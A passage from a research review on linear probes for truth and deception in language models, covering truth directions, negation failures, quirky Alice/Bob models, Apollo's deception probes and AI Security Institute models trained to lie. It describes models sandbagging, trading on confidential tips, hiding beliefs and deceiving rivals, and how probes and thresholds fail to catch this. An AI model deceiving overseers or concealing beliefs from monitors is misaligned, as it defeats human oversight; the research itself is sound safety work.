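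*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether models could use the grid. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two squares below, and then a new word to apply it to. On a four-by-four grid, four open models were about 40% accurate. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead of the walk, some of them exceeded 75%. So they could learn the rule, and their activations encoded the grid, but they made little use of it. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "largely inert". GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

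In September 2026, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues reported in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that putting up to 32 solved examples before the question raised accuracy in nine models from seven families. Each example had its own walk and its own assignment of words to squares. But a probe for which words were neighbours scored about the same however many examples the prompt contained.

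To test whether the models were now using the grid, Matsutani and colleagues removed what the probe had found, retrained the probe, and repeated this many times. They compared the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. Removing the grid did more extra damage when the prompt included solved examples, so the models were relying on it more. Matsutani and colleagues describe this use as still partial and note that shortcuts such as ruling out wrong answers also contributed to the gains.

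The probe's score therefore did not show how much a model used its map. Adding examples to the prompt also changed which directions in activation space represented the grid, and probes trained on prompts with examples failed on prompts without them. An overseer's probe could likewise fail to detect a representation when the model is given a new kind of prompt, even though the information is still there.

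### From public facts to uncheckable ones

Locations and dates are unusually well suited to probing. People write about them constantly, so a compact record of them helps a model predict text, and researchers have tens of thousands of correct answers for training and checking the probe. Success with them shows that a model can store public facts in a simple form, but if people can't check a fact, the model might store it differently or not store it at all.

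The probes did far worse on New York's schools, bridges and housing blocks, most of which are obscure, than on places worldwide. Probes may be less accurate on subjects people have written less about, though the comparison isn't exact, because telling apart two places in one city takes more precision. The largest model also improved most over the smaller ones on New York, so the gap could narrow with scale.

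When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a country, they removed it only from the probe's training data, and Llama 2 had still been trained on text about it. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) has models describe parts of Los Angeles and London that their training examples did not cover. But people know what is in those areas, so the test does not cover the important case for oversight, where the model could work out the truth and people believe something else.

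Researchers could create that case by writing thousands of travellers' diaries about an invented country and training a model on them. The diaries would give the correct location of most towns. For a few towns, every traveller would state the same wrong location, but the journey times would imply the right one. The researchers would train a probe only on the correctly located towns and then apply it to the others. If the probe gave the true locations, and word vectors computed from the same diaries did not, the model would be storing inferred facts in the same simple form as stated ones. If the probe gave the locations the travellers believed, it would be a human simulator.

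Researchers could then edit the activations to change where the model places a town, and check whether the predicted journey times changed to match. This would test whether the model uses its map, much as Davis wanted, without relying on the probe's mistakes. Even a complete success would not address ontology mismatch, because location is a concept people already have.

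## Whether a truth direction tracks what the model believes

Probes for places and dates each recover one kind of fact. A single probe that indicated whether the model takes any given statement to be true would be much more useful to an overseer. CCS searched for one without labels and often found something else. The search is easier with labels, and people can supply thousands of them for simple statements. But a direction found this way may track something that only happens to agree with the labels.

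### Early probes and the word "not"

For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (April 2023), Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They then trained a small non-linear classifier to tell true from false using a model's activations on five topics, and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, it averaged 71% accuracy on OPT and 83% on Llama 2, two Meta models with about 7 billion parameters. OPT was about 54% accurate when asked directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

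The classifier measured more than how probable OPT found a sentence. OPT found "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times more probable than "The world is round and rotates", partly because the first sentence is shorter. But the classifier gave the first sentence a 3% chance of being true and the second a 62% chance.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the classifier for a larger LLaMA model and tested it on sentences containing "not". Depending on the layer, it was 81 to 83% accurate on scientific facts such as "The earth orbits the sun", but only 37 to 41% accurate on negations such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", which is worse than guessing. They then retrained it on the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies, but its accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53 to 60%, slightly better than guessing.

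A score below 50% means the classifier found a real pattern whose relationship to truth reverses in negated sentences. For example, it might have learned to detect whether the main words belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not" in the sentence.

### Simple statements and their opposites

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) thought confusing test sentences were part of the problem. They wrote statements so simple that the models had almost certainly learned whether they were true, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Each set of statements used one template. The researchers made opposite statements by adding "not" or replacing "larger" with "smaller".

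Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where Llama 2 might store a statement's truth. The prompt ended by asking whether a statement that placed Chicago in Canada was true. They copied in activations from a run that had "Toronto" instead. This moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement, and the point where the model was about to answer. They took their readings at the end of the statement, usually at the full stop, because the model has read the whole claim by then but has not begun to answer.

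They plotted these activations along the two directions of greatest variation. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements formed separate clusters, even though the plotting method used no labels. Every sentence in a set had the same form, so truth was one of the few things that varied.

The direction separating true from false statements sometimes differed between sets of statements. In the 13B model, the direction for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B model the two agreed. For statements about cities and their negations, the two directions were opposite in the 13B model's early layers, at right angles in later ones, and aligned in layers after that.

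### Two directions for truth

In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed an explanation for the failures on negation. In their account, truth occupies two directions. One of them, t_G, separates true from false in every sentence. The other, t_P, does so in ordinary sentences but reverses in negated ones. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an ordinary sentence and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

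h = (average for that kind of sentence) + τ t_G + τ p t_P.

In ordinary sentences, true and false differ along t_G + t_P, and in negated sentences along t_G − t_P. A probe trained only on ordinary sentences will learn something close to t_G + t_P. How well it does on negated ones depends on

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖².

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe labels negated sentences backwards. If the two are equally long, the probe doesn't help with negated sentences, and if t_G is longer, it works. Marks and Tegmark saw all three arrangements in their plots.

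Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured both directions throughout Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and his co-authors had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers t_G accounted for more. A probe trained on ordinary sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 but worked well in the middle layers. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's computation, not a general property of truth. This doesn't fully explain the earlier failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann had probed the last few layers.

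The term τp combines two features, truth and negation. In 2024 Sam Marks asked what it means that models seem to represent arbitrary combinations of features. If they do, the problem extends well beyond negation. For example, if every training statement is in English, a probe can't distinguish truth from a combined feature that matches truth in English and reverses it in French. Varying the language in the training data would fix this, but researchers can only vary the properties they think of.

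### Mass-mean probing

The usual way to fit a linear probe is logistic regression. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,  p(true) = σ(θ·x).

Suppose activations have only two coordinates. Truth adds (2, 0) to a statement's activations and falsehood adds (−2, 0). A second feature, whether the statement is about Europe, adds (1, 1) if it is and (−1, −1) if it isn't.

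| | About Europe | About elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| True | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| False | (−1, 1) | (−3, −1) |

The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so the difference between them is θ = (4, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. Logistic regression instead gives the direction with the widest gap between the groups, (1, −1). The first coordinate minus the second is 2 for both true statements and −2 for both false ones, so the second feature cancels out. This direction separates the groups more cleanly, but it is 45 degrees away from the direction of truth.

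The difference matters when researchers edit the activations. Adding θ to the average false statement moves it from (−2, 0) to (2, 0), the average true statement. Adding (2, −2) changes the logistic probe's output by the same amount, but moves the statement to (0, −2). The probe classifies it as true, but no real statement has activations like that, so the rest of the network may not respond as it would to a true statement.

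Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the same split in three newer models. They tested a range of directions between the plain difference in averages and a version corrected for other variation, and compared their effects at strengths that disrupted unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, different directions were best for detecting the concept and for changing the model's behaviour. The best direction for steering was closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. This is another reason not to conclude from a failed edit that a model doesn't use the information.

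### Making false statements pass as true

In the larger models, probes often worked on kinds of statements they hadn't been trained on. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, then used them to classify statements about the English meanings of Spanish words as true or false. The probes were over 95% accurate with every fitting method they used.

They then tested whether the models used these directions. The prompt gave two translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE" and asked for the label of a third. Let D be the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". The effect of an edit that should make false statements look true is

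effect = (D after the edit − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The table also covers edits in the other direction.

| Probe's training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
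|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities changed which statements about Spanish vocabulary the model labelled true, which is good evidence that the model uses something common to both. But the direction in the last row, learned from text with no factual claims, also made the model label many false translations as true. The examples in that text differed only in whether the final token was the model's most likely choice or its hundredth. Truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 among these translations, so this experiment can't separate their effects. It also tested only the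 labels the model gave, and a model that uses the direction to label statements might not use it when deciding what to do.

### What else the direction could be

Levinstein and Herrmann listed properties, such as "true and easily verified online" and "believed by most Westerners", that match truth on any set of statements people can label with confidence. Well-chosen test statements can distinguish the most important alternatives from truth.

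| The direction may track | It would then differ from truth on |
|---|---|
| Likely text | True sentences that people rarely write, and false ones they often write |
| Common belief | Errors that most people share |
| Agreement with the prompt | Statements that fit a false premise given earlier |
| A character's belief | Claims that the character believes and the model otherwise rejects |

There is fairly strong evidence that truth directions don't simply track likely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", so false negated sentences are often more likely than true ones. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on sets of negated sentences like this, while probes trained on true and false statements and their negations did well.

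The possibility that a truth direction tracks common belief is much harder to rule out. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and say they cannot distinguish truth from what is commonly believed. A probe that classifies popular myths as false may still track educated opinion, as may the directions found on TruthfulQA.

### Premises, instructions and wording

A probe's readings change with the prompt. As Poulis and colleagues summarise it, *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that placing a premise before a statement can shift a probe's output for that statement. Poulis and colleagues added only the question "Is the following correct?", which gives no new information. For simple facts about cities, the truth direction with this question was almost at right angles to the direction without it in the early and middle layers. In some layers, probes trained without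 the question lost much of their accuracy when it was added. However, different wordings of the question gave very similar directions.

We would expect some of this if the direction tracks belief. A relevant premise should sometimes change a reader's mind, and being asked to judge a sentence may start a calculation that reading it does not. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that relevant context usually changed the truth representation more than random context did, which fits this explanation. It would be evidence against the explanation if the representation followed a premise that the model had good reason to distrust.

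The direction may also depend on how researchers built it. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for whether a model recognises that it is being tested, computed as differences in averages, like mass-mean directions. Two directions built with the same wording but different tasks were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built with different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and apparent test-awareness ranged from +0.94 to −0.82 depending on the wording.

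Noël points out that researchers build truth directions the same way, but did not measure any. Truth directions should be less vulnerable because true and false statements can share a template, while prompts with and without a test announcement must differ in wording. Still, an overseer who compares two models using one prompt may mostly be measuring how each responds to that prompt.

### Aristotle, Darwin and the conspiracy theorist

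A language model told to play Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether the truth direction tracks the character's beliefs. They wrote false claims that a historical figure would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether exists for Darwin, and false claims on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. They then induced 15 personas in Llama 3.3 70B by several methods.

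They also tested behaviour by having the model assert a claim, telling it that many experts disagree, and recording whether it stood by the claim. Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For comparison, they included a model trained on bad medical advice that showed emergent misalignment, a broad turn towards harmful behaviour that can follow from narrow training. The probe's scale runs from 0, the average false statement, to 1, the average true one.

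| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the last row, the probe score covers only false statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, while the other two columns cover a wider range of false claims.

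The models trained on 300 answers played their characters convincingly but often gave up the characters' false beliefs when challenged, sometimes while staying in character. Prompting alone also left the truth representation almost unchanged, which counts against the idea that the probe simply follows the character. The direction separating claims the character would accept from claims it would reject was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, which also counts against that idea.

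The behavioural results make the probe more credible as a measure of belief. The persona-trained models defended a claim about 27% of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation above average, compared with 7% when it was one standard deviation below. The correlation is weak, at 0.21. One measure isn't enough, because the intensively trained models defended their claims about as often as the misaligned model did, but their probe scores rose less than half as much.

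*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, deception and lying. When the model played a character such as a conspiracy theorist, many of the probes failed to flag the character's falsehoods, especially if the text included the model's answers in character. All eight also failed at least one test for misleading correlations. An overseer therefore can't assume that a probe tracks the assistant's usual beliefs when the model is playing someone else.

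### Why predicting text could produce a truth direction

Levinstein and Herrmann argued, much as Burns had, that tracking truth may help a language model predict the next token. They were replying to critics, who often argue that models don't have beliefs because they only predict tokens. In Azaria and Mitchell's example, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to go on to call this an old misconception, while a text that says the Earth orbits the sun may move on to the other planets.

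Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turned this into a model small enough to analyse. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true ones, and false near false. Each training text has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

Here x might stand for "the capital of France", y for "Paris", x′ for "Churchill's nationality" and y′ for "British". Both answers are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

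A network that has memorised the facts can use the first answer to predict the second. If the text says that the capital of France is Paris, the next answer will probably be right too, and if it says Rome, the next answer could be anything. With a very large number of possible answers, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the network

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second answer. This is one bit when half the texts are true, and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the network learned to separate true from false. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but a linear probe could not detect truth until about 7,500.

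The simplest version of the network makes the separation by subtraction. With all its internal strengths set to 1, it combines the first two tokens into

(stored answer for x) − y + (subject that y belongs to) − x.

For France and Paris this is Paris − Paris + France − France, which is zero. For France and Rome it is Paris − Rome + Italy − France, and nothing cancels. A standard step called layer normalisation then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. This enlarges the signal for the next answer when the terms cancel, so the network predicts it confidently, and shrinks that signal when they don't. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this network a linear probe can separate true from false after the rescaling but not before.

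Their evidence that real text has the assumed pattern is weaker. In a collection of news articles, two mentions of events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as expected by chance. But such labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that a strike was called off, the strike is labelled false even though the report is true.

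A test on Llama 3 8B is more convincing. The model read two sentences about which languages people speak, then completed a third. It gave the correct answer about 4.5 times as much probability when the first two sentences were true as when they were false. After false sentences, shifting its activations from the false average towards the true average tended to raise that probability. The model therefore seems to use its truth direction to predict how reliable the rest of a text will be. Tracking reliability is useful for predicting text, but it is also close to tracking "agreement with the prompt" or the writer's beliefs.

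### Facts that no human has written down

In the toy model, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a subject in training. If most texts gave the same wrong capital for a country, the network would memorise it and treat the right one as a mismatch. Real text could have the same effect, because an error that careful writers share appears mostly among true statements, and a model predicts better if it groups the error with them. Training to predict text therefore favours tracking what reliable writers say, even when they are wrong.

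If nobody has ever written a fact down, the toy network has no stored answer to compare a claim with. A large model might work out the answer and then compare the claim with it in the same way. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", and it separated true from false statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. This is some evidence that calculated and remembered answers may share a truth direction.

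But this quickly stopped working as the problems got harder. A probe trained on one operation did much worse on two, and even worse on three. When the model was instructed to judge correctness, even a probe trained on three-operation sums scored only 0.59 on new ones. Counting had a similar effect. A probe trained on whether two listed cities are both in a country scored 0.57 when the list had five cities and the claim gave a number. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present but along a different direction.

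Poulis and colleagues did not check whether these models, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, could answer the questions. A stronger model might complete the calculation and store the result along the usual direction. The mechanism could then extend to facts that a model can infer before the point where the probe reads its activations. The mechanism doesn't guarantee this, though, because ordinary text rarely rewards a model for judging a claim when no writer knew whether it was true. Burns's imagined list of extremely hard questions with correct answers would reward this, but someone would first have to know the answers.

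### Telling belief from its rivals

Levinstein and Herrmann compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but they aren't what he believes. He buys shares according to his own predictions. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something:

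- it carries information about that thing
- the system uses it in its task
- it can be wrong.

Accurate probes meet the first condition, and the edits to Llama 2 are evidence for the second, at least when the task is to label statements. Few of these experiments test the third. Marks and Tegmark chose statements the models were almost sure to know, so truth and belief coincided. A probe for belief should give the wrong answer when the model is mistaken. It should also indicate when the model has no view, which a true-or-false probe cannot do. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) therefore proposes probes with more than two classes.

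An experiment could combine these conditions. Suppose a model is planning a delivery route, and reliable but outdated traffic records lead it to conclude that an open bridge is closed. A belief probe trained on unrelated facts should indicate "closed". The researchers would then add a rumour that the bridge is open, a survey in which most residents think so, and an instruction to role-play a driver who is sure it is open. If the model still plans a detour, the probe should still indicate "closed".

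Researchers would then edit the activations along the probe's direction. If the direction represents the model's belief about whether the bridge is open, the edit should make the model send the van across, shorten its estimate of the journey and stop warning the customer about a delay. If only its answer to "Is the bridge open?" changes, the model uses the direction to answer questions, and an overseer would learn little from it about where the van will go.

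## Whether the readings hold when a model deceives or knows more than its overseers

Researchers mostly test truth directions on statements they wrote themselves, which the model only reads. An overseer needs readings that stay accurate when the model itself gives false answers, including on questions too hard for people to label. In December 2023, researchers at EleutherAI and the University of Washington created a small-scale version of this situation in the lab.

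### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly if the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a particular mistake if it contained "Bob". Bob follows a different wrong rule in each task. In the addition task, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 45 he accepts 78 and rejects 68. When he judges whether one sentence contradicts another, he only checks whether the second contains a word like "not". They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 such tasks, which produced 96 quirky models with up to 12 billion parameters.

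The main probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to track either. Testing on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned. In the middle layers, probes usually kept tracking the correct answer even when the model went on to give Bob's. In later layers, they sometimes tracked the model's output instead.

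Mallen and colleagues scored each probe by the share of a performance gap it recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The floor was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling was the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's prompts and applied it to Bob's. In a harder test, they trained it on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied it to the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap.

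This is not very surprising for addition, because a model probably has to work out the true sum to make Bob's mistake. But Bob's rule about contradictions can be applied without understanding either sentence, and the best method still recovered 86% of the gap on that task. The models had apparently worked out correct answers that they didn't need for their output, which is the kind of knowledge ELK is supposed to draw out. On science questions, the same method recovered only 40% of the gap.

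Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of ARC's anomaly detection. They recorded the probes' normal outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged any prompt whose outputs were far from normal. The better versions separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of about 0.95, despite being fitted without any examples of Bob. The detector did clearly worse on tasks where the models had not really learned Bob's mistakes, even though the name changed in those tasks too, which suggests that it was not responding only to the name.

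CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions. It therefore gained nothing from its main advantage, which is that it needs no labels and so should be able to make use of the full set.

These results are among the most encouraging for ELK, but a quirky model gives wrong answers because a name appears in the prompt, not because it has any incentive to deceive. The fine-tuning was also light, and when the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%.

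### Apollo's deception probes

Many lies aren't responses to a question with a checkable answer, so researchers have also trained probes to detect deception itself. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes an influential one that Apollo Research built in 2025. Apollo prompted a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply in both cases, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. The probe learned to tell from the activations which prompt the model had received. Apollo left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe had to detect the instruction rather than whether the statement turned out to be true.

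Apollo then tested the probe on more realistic deception. In one scenario a model working as a stock trader acts on a confidential tip, against company policy, and has to explain the trade to its manager. In another it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging). *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

An overseer using a probe also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the probe raises an alarm. Apollo reported that with a 1% false-alarm rate the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

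### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied Apollo's probing method to ten sets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma 2 9B. The average AUROC was 0.689. On one set, in which models face pressure to deny facts they know, it was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

They suspected the problem was the pair of instructions used in training, so they trained about 2,000 probes, varying the pair and several other choices. The choice of instructions accounted for about 71% of the differences in performance, and the choice of layer for less than 3%. The best single pair raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Picking a different pair for each set of responses, from a list that covered bluffing, concealment, exaggeration and other kinds of deception, raised the average to 0.797. A pair about dishonesty under pressure improved the worst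 result from 0.374 to 0.697.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a matching probe for each. There is good evidence that deception takes several forms inside a model, but the 0.797 figure is optimistic because they chose each pair after seeing how well it did. Tests on synthetic data suggest that someone who knows what kind of deception to expect could get the gain in advance, but an overseer often won't know that.

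The activations can contain the information a probe needs even when the probe transfers poorly. On nine of the ten sets, a probe trained on part of the set scored at least 0.993 on the rest. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception, and it scored only 0.606 on sandbagging. Restricting it to about 14 well-chosen directions in the same activations raised the score to about 0.83, but they needed labelled examples of sandbagging to choose those directions. When a language model chose directions from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the score was 0.662.

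### False alarms on fiction and obedience

Natarajan and colleagues also describe follow-up work on Apollo's method in which probes often flagged harmless fiction and role-play as deceptive. Such false positives would be a serious nuisance for a company whose customers regularly ask for stories. An earlier analysis had concluded that classifiers built from similar pairs of instructions mostly distinguished recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction.

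*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* suggests that probes also confuse honesty with doing what the model is supposed to do. In one test, the model is told to calculate 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The test compares how probes rate a correct answer in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in square brackets, "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, seven of the eight earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. In their training data, honest responses had usually also done what the model was supposed to do, and the probes had apparently learned to detect a mix of the two.

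### Knowing what the model believed

All of these scores depend on someone having correctly labelled which responses are deceptive. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence, because a label depends on what the model believed and wanted.

Deception can be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, or a strategy based on what the audience will conclude, like a poker player's bluff. A researcher can try to distinguish them by changing what the audience seems to know. If the behaviour continues even when the audience is obviously sceptical, it is probably a learned habit. By this standard the quirky models' answers to Bob are probably reflexes, so a probe that detects them may not detect planned deception.

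Another problem is that an apparent lie may be role-play. In one widely used honesty test, the prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents and that the President is asking about a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a thriller scene, including stage directions ("I snap to attention"). The test counts this as a lie, though the model seems to be writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would most likely write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. Apollo's stock-trading scenario raises the same doubt because its prompt also gives the model an elaborate character to play.

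A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. It kept saying so even after they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, whereas it readily dropped the secret agent role. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label its answer a lie, but the model may have believed it.

Wrong labels can make a probe look better or worse than it is. A probe may lose points for correctly not flagging the secret agent, or gain them for flagging him when it has only detected fiction. Labels like these could explain some of the low scores that Natarajan and colleagues found, since several of their test sets used the same kind of scenario.

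Smith and colleagues considered several ways around the problem. Researchers could ignore the model's motives and look only for statements it believes to be false, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could rely on the model's written reasoning, but this would miss any lie the model doesn't plan in words. Or they could train a belief into the model, but they would then need to check that the training had worked. Cooney and colleagues add that the check is circular, because showing that a model believes something other than what it says already means detecting a lie. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can detect in some other way.

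### Trained liars with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute accepted this limit and tried to get the labels right. They examined seven families of models that others had trained to lie, and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 of their own, based on Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

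One of these models acts as if its user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, but when asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. The two generations of gender models acted on the user's assumed gender 60% and 78% of the time in new situations where gender mattered, so they had learned more than a fixed response.

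The researchers first tested detectors on models prompted to lie. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, detection improved as the models became more capable. Detection was much worse on the models trained to lie. The table gives median results for two probes, Apollo's and one that reads the activations when the model answers the question "did you lie?". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing would score 0.5.

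| Probe | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Apollo's probe still usually scored lies higher than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its accuracy was close to chance because its threshold was badly set. The researchers had chosen the threshold using ordinary conversations, as a developer would have to. Choosing a better one would require examples of the lies the probe needs to detect.

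Training only partly explains the drop in accuracy. When Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt, Apollo's probe was still near chance, so it seems to have trouble with this kind of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models, so training probably did cause its drop.

### When the right answer and the rewarded answer differ

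In September 2026 Jayabahu showed how a probe can fail this way even when the truth is easy to recover. In his game, the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

| Who asks | Secret value | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

With allies the secret and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could learn either. With rivals they are always opposite, which means that

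AUROC for the secret = 1 − AUROC for the rewarded answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on a mixture of allies and rivals still scored 1.000 for the secret when applied to rivals. Probes trained only on allies scored an average of 0.006 on the same activations, and someone who expected them to measure truth might conclude from that score that the model had learned to hide it.

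This is a small instance of ARC's problem with the reporter. Checking the probe on additional honest conversations doesn't help. In another experiment, Jayabahu compared two probes on Llama 3.1 8B, which had been instructed to deceive rivals. Both probes were 100% accurate with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080. As with the quirky models, the choice of layer matters. In the models where ally-trained probes were backwards at later layers, ally-trained probes at earlier layers tracked the secret perfectly.

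*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* supports the same remedy. The paper added training questions on which the system prompt orders the model always to answer wrongly, so that obeying the prompt no longer always meant answering truthfully. The test then placed true and false answers after the same prompt, such as one telling the model to be a staunch flat-earther. On Llama 3.3 70B, the new probe scored 0.976, while the eight earlier probes scored between 0.325 and 0.901.

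However, a developer who hasn't yet caught a model deceiving has no examples of its deception to add to the mixture. Jayabahu's mixed probes also had about twice as much training data, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. And since the prompt stated the secret, the probes may have read a stored copy of it rather than a conclusion the model had reached. He tested this by making the model work out the secret from the lengths of two queues. On Gemma, a probe stayed at chance until after layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated secret was readable by layer 4. The probe therefore seems to have read a computed result, but this model was following an instruction to deceive. All three attempts to use reinforcement learning to teach the game with computed secrets failed.

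The model may not use the direction either. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma's activations along it made at most 2 answers in 1,000 truthful.

### More varied training data

If narrow training data causes these confusions, a much broader collection might help. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), by Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested this with 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, including deception games, ordinary questions with follow-ups, and assistants that misreport a tool's output. In nearly all the false examples, the model contradicts a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on what a particular model believes.

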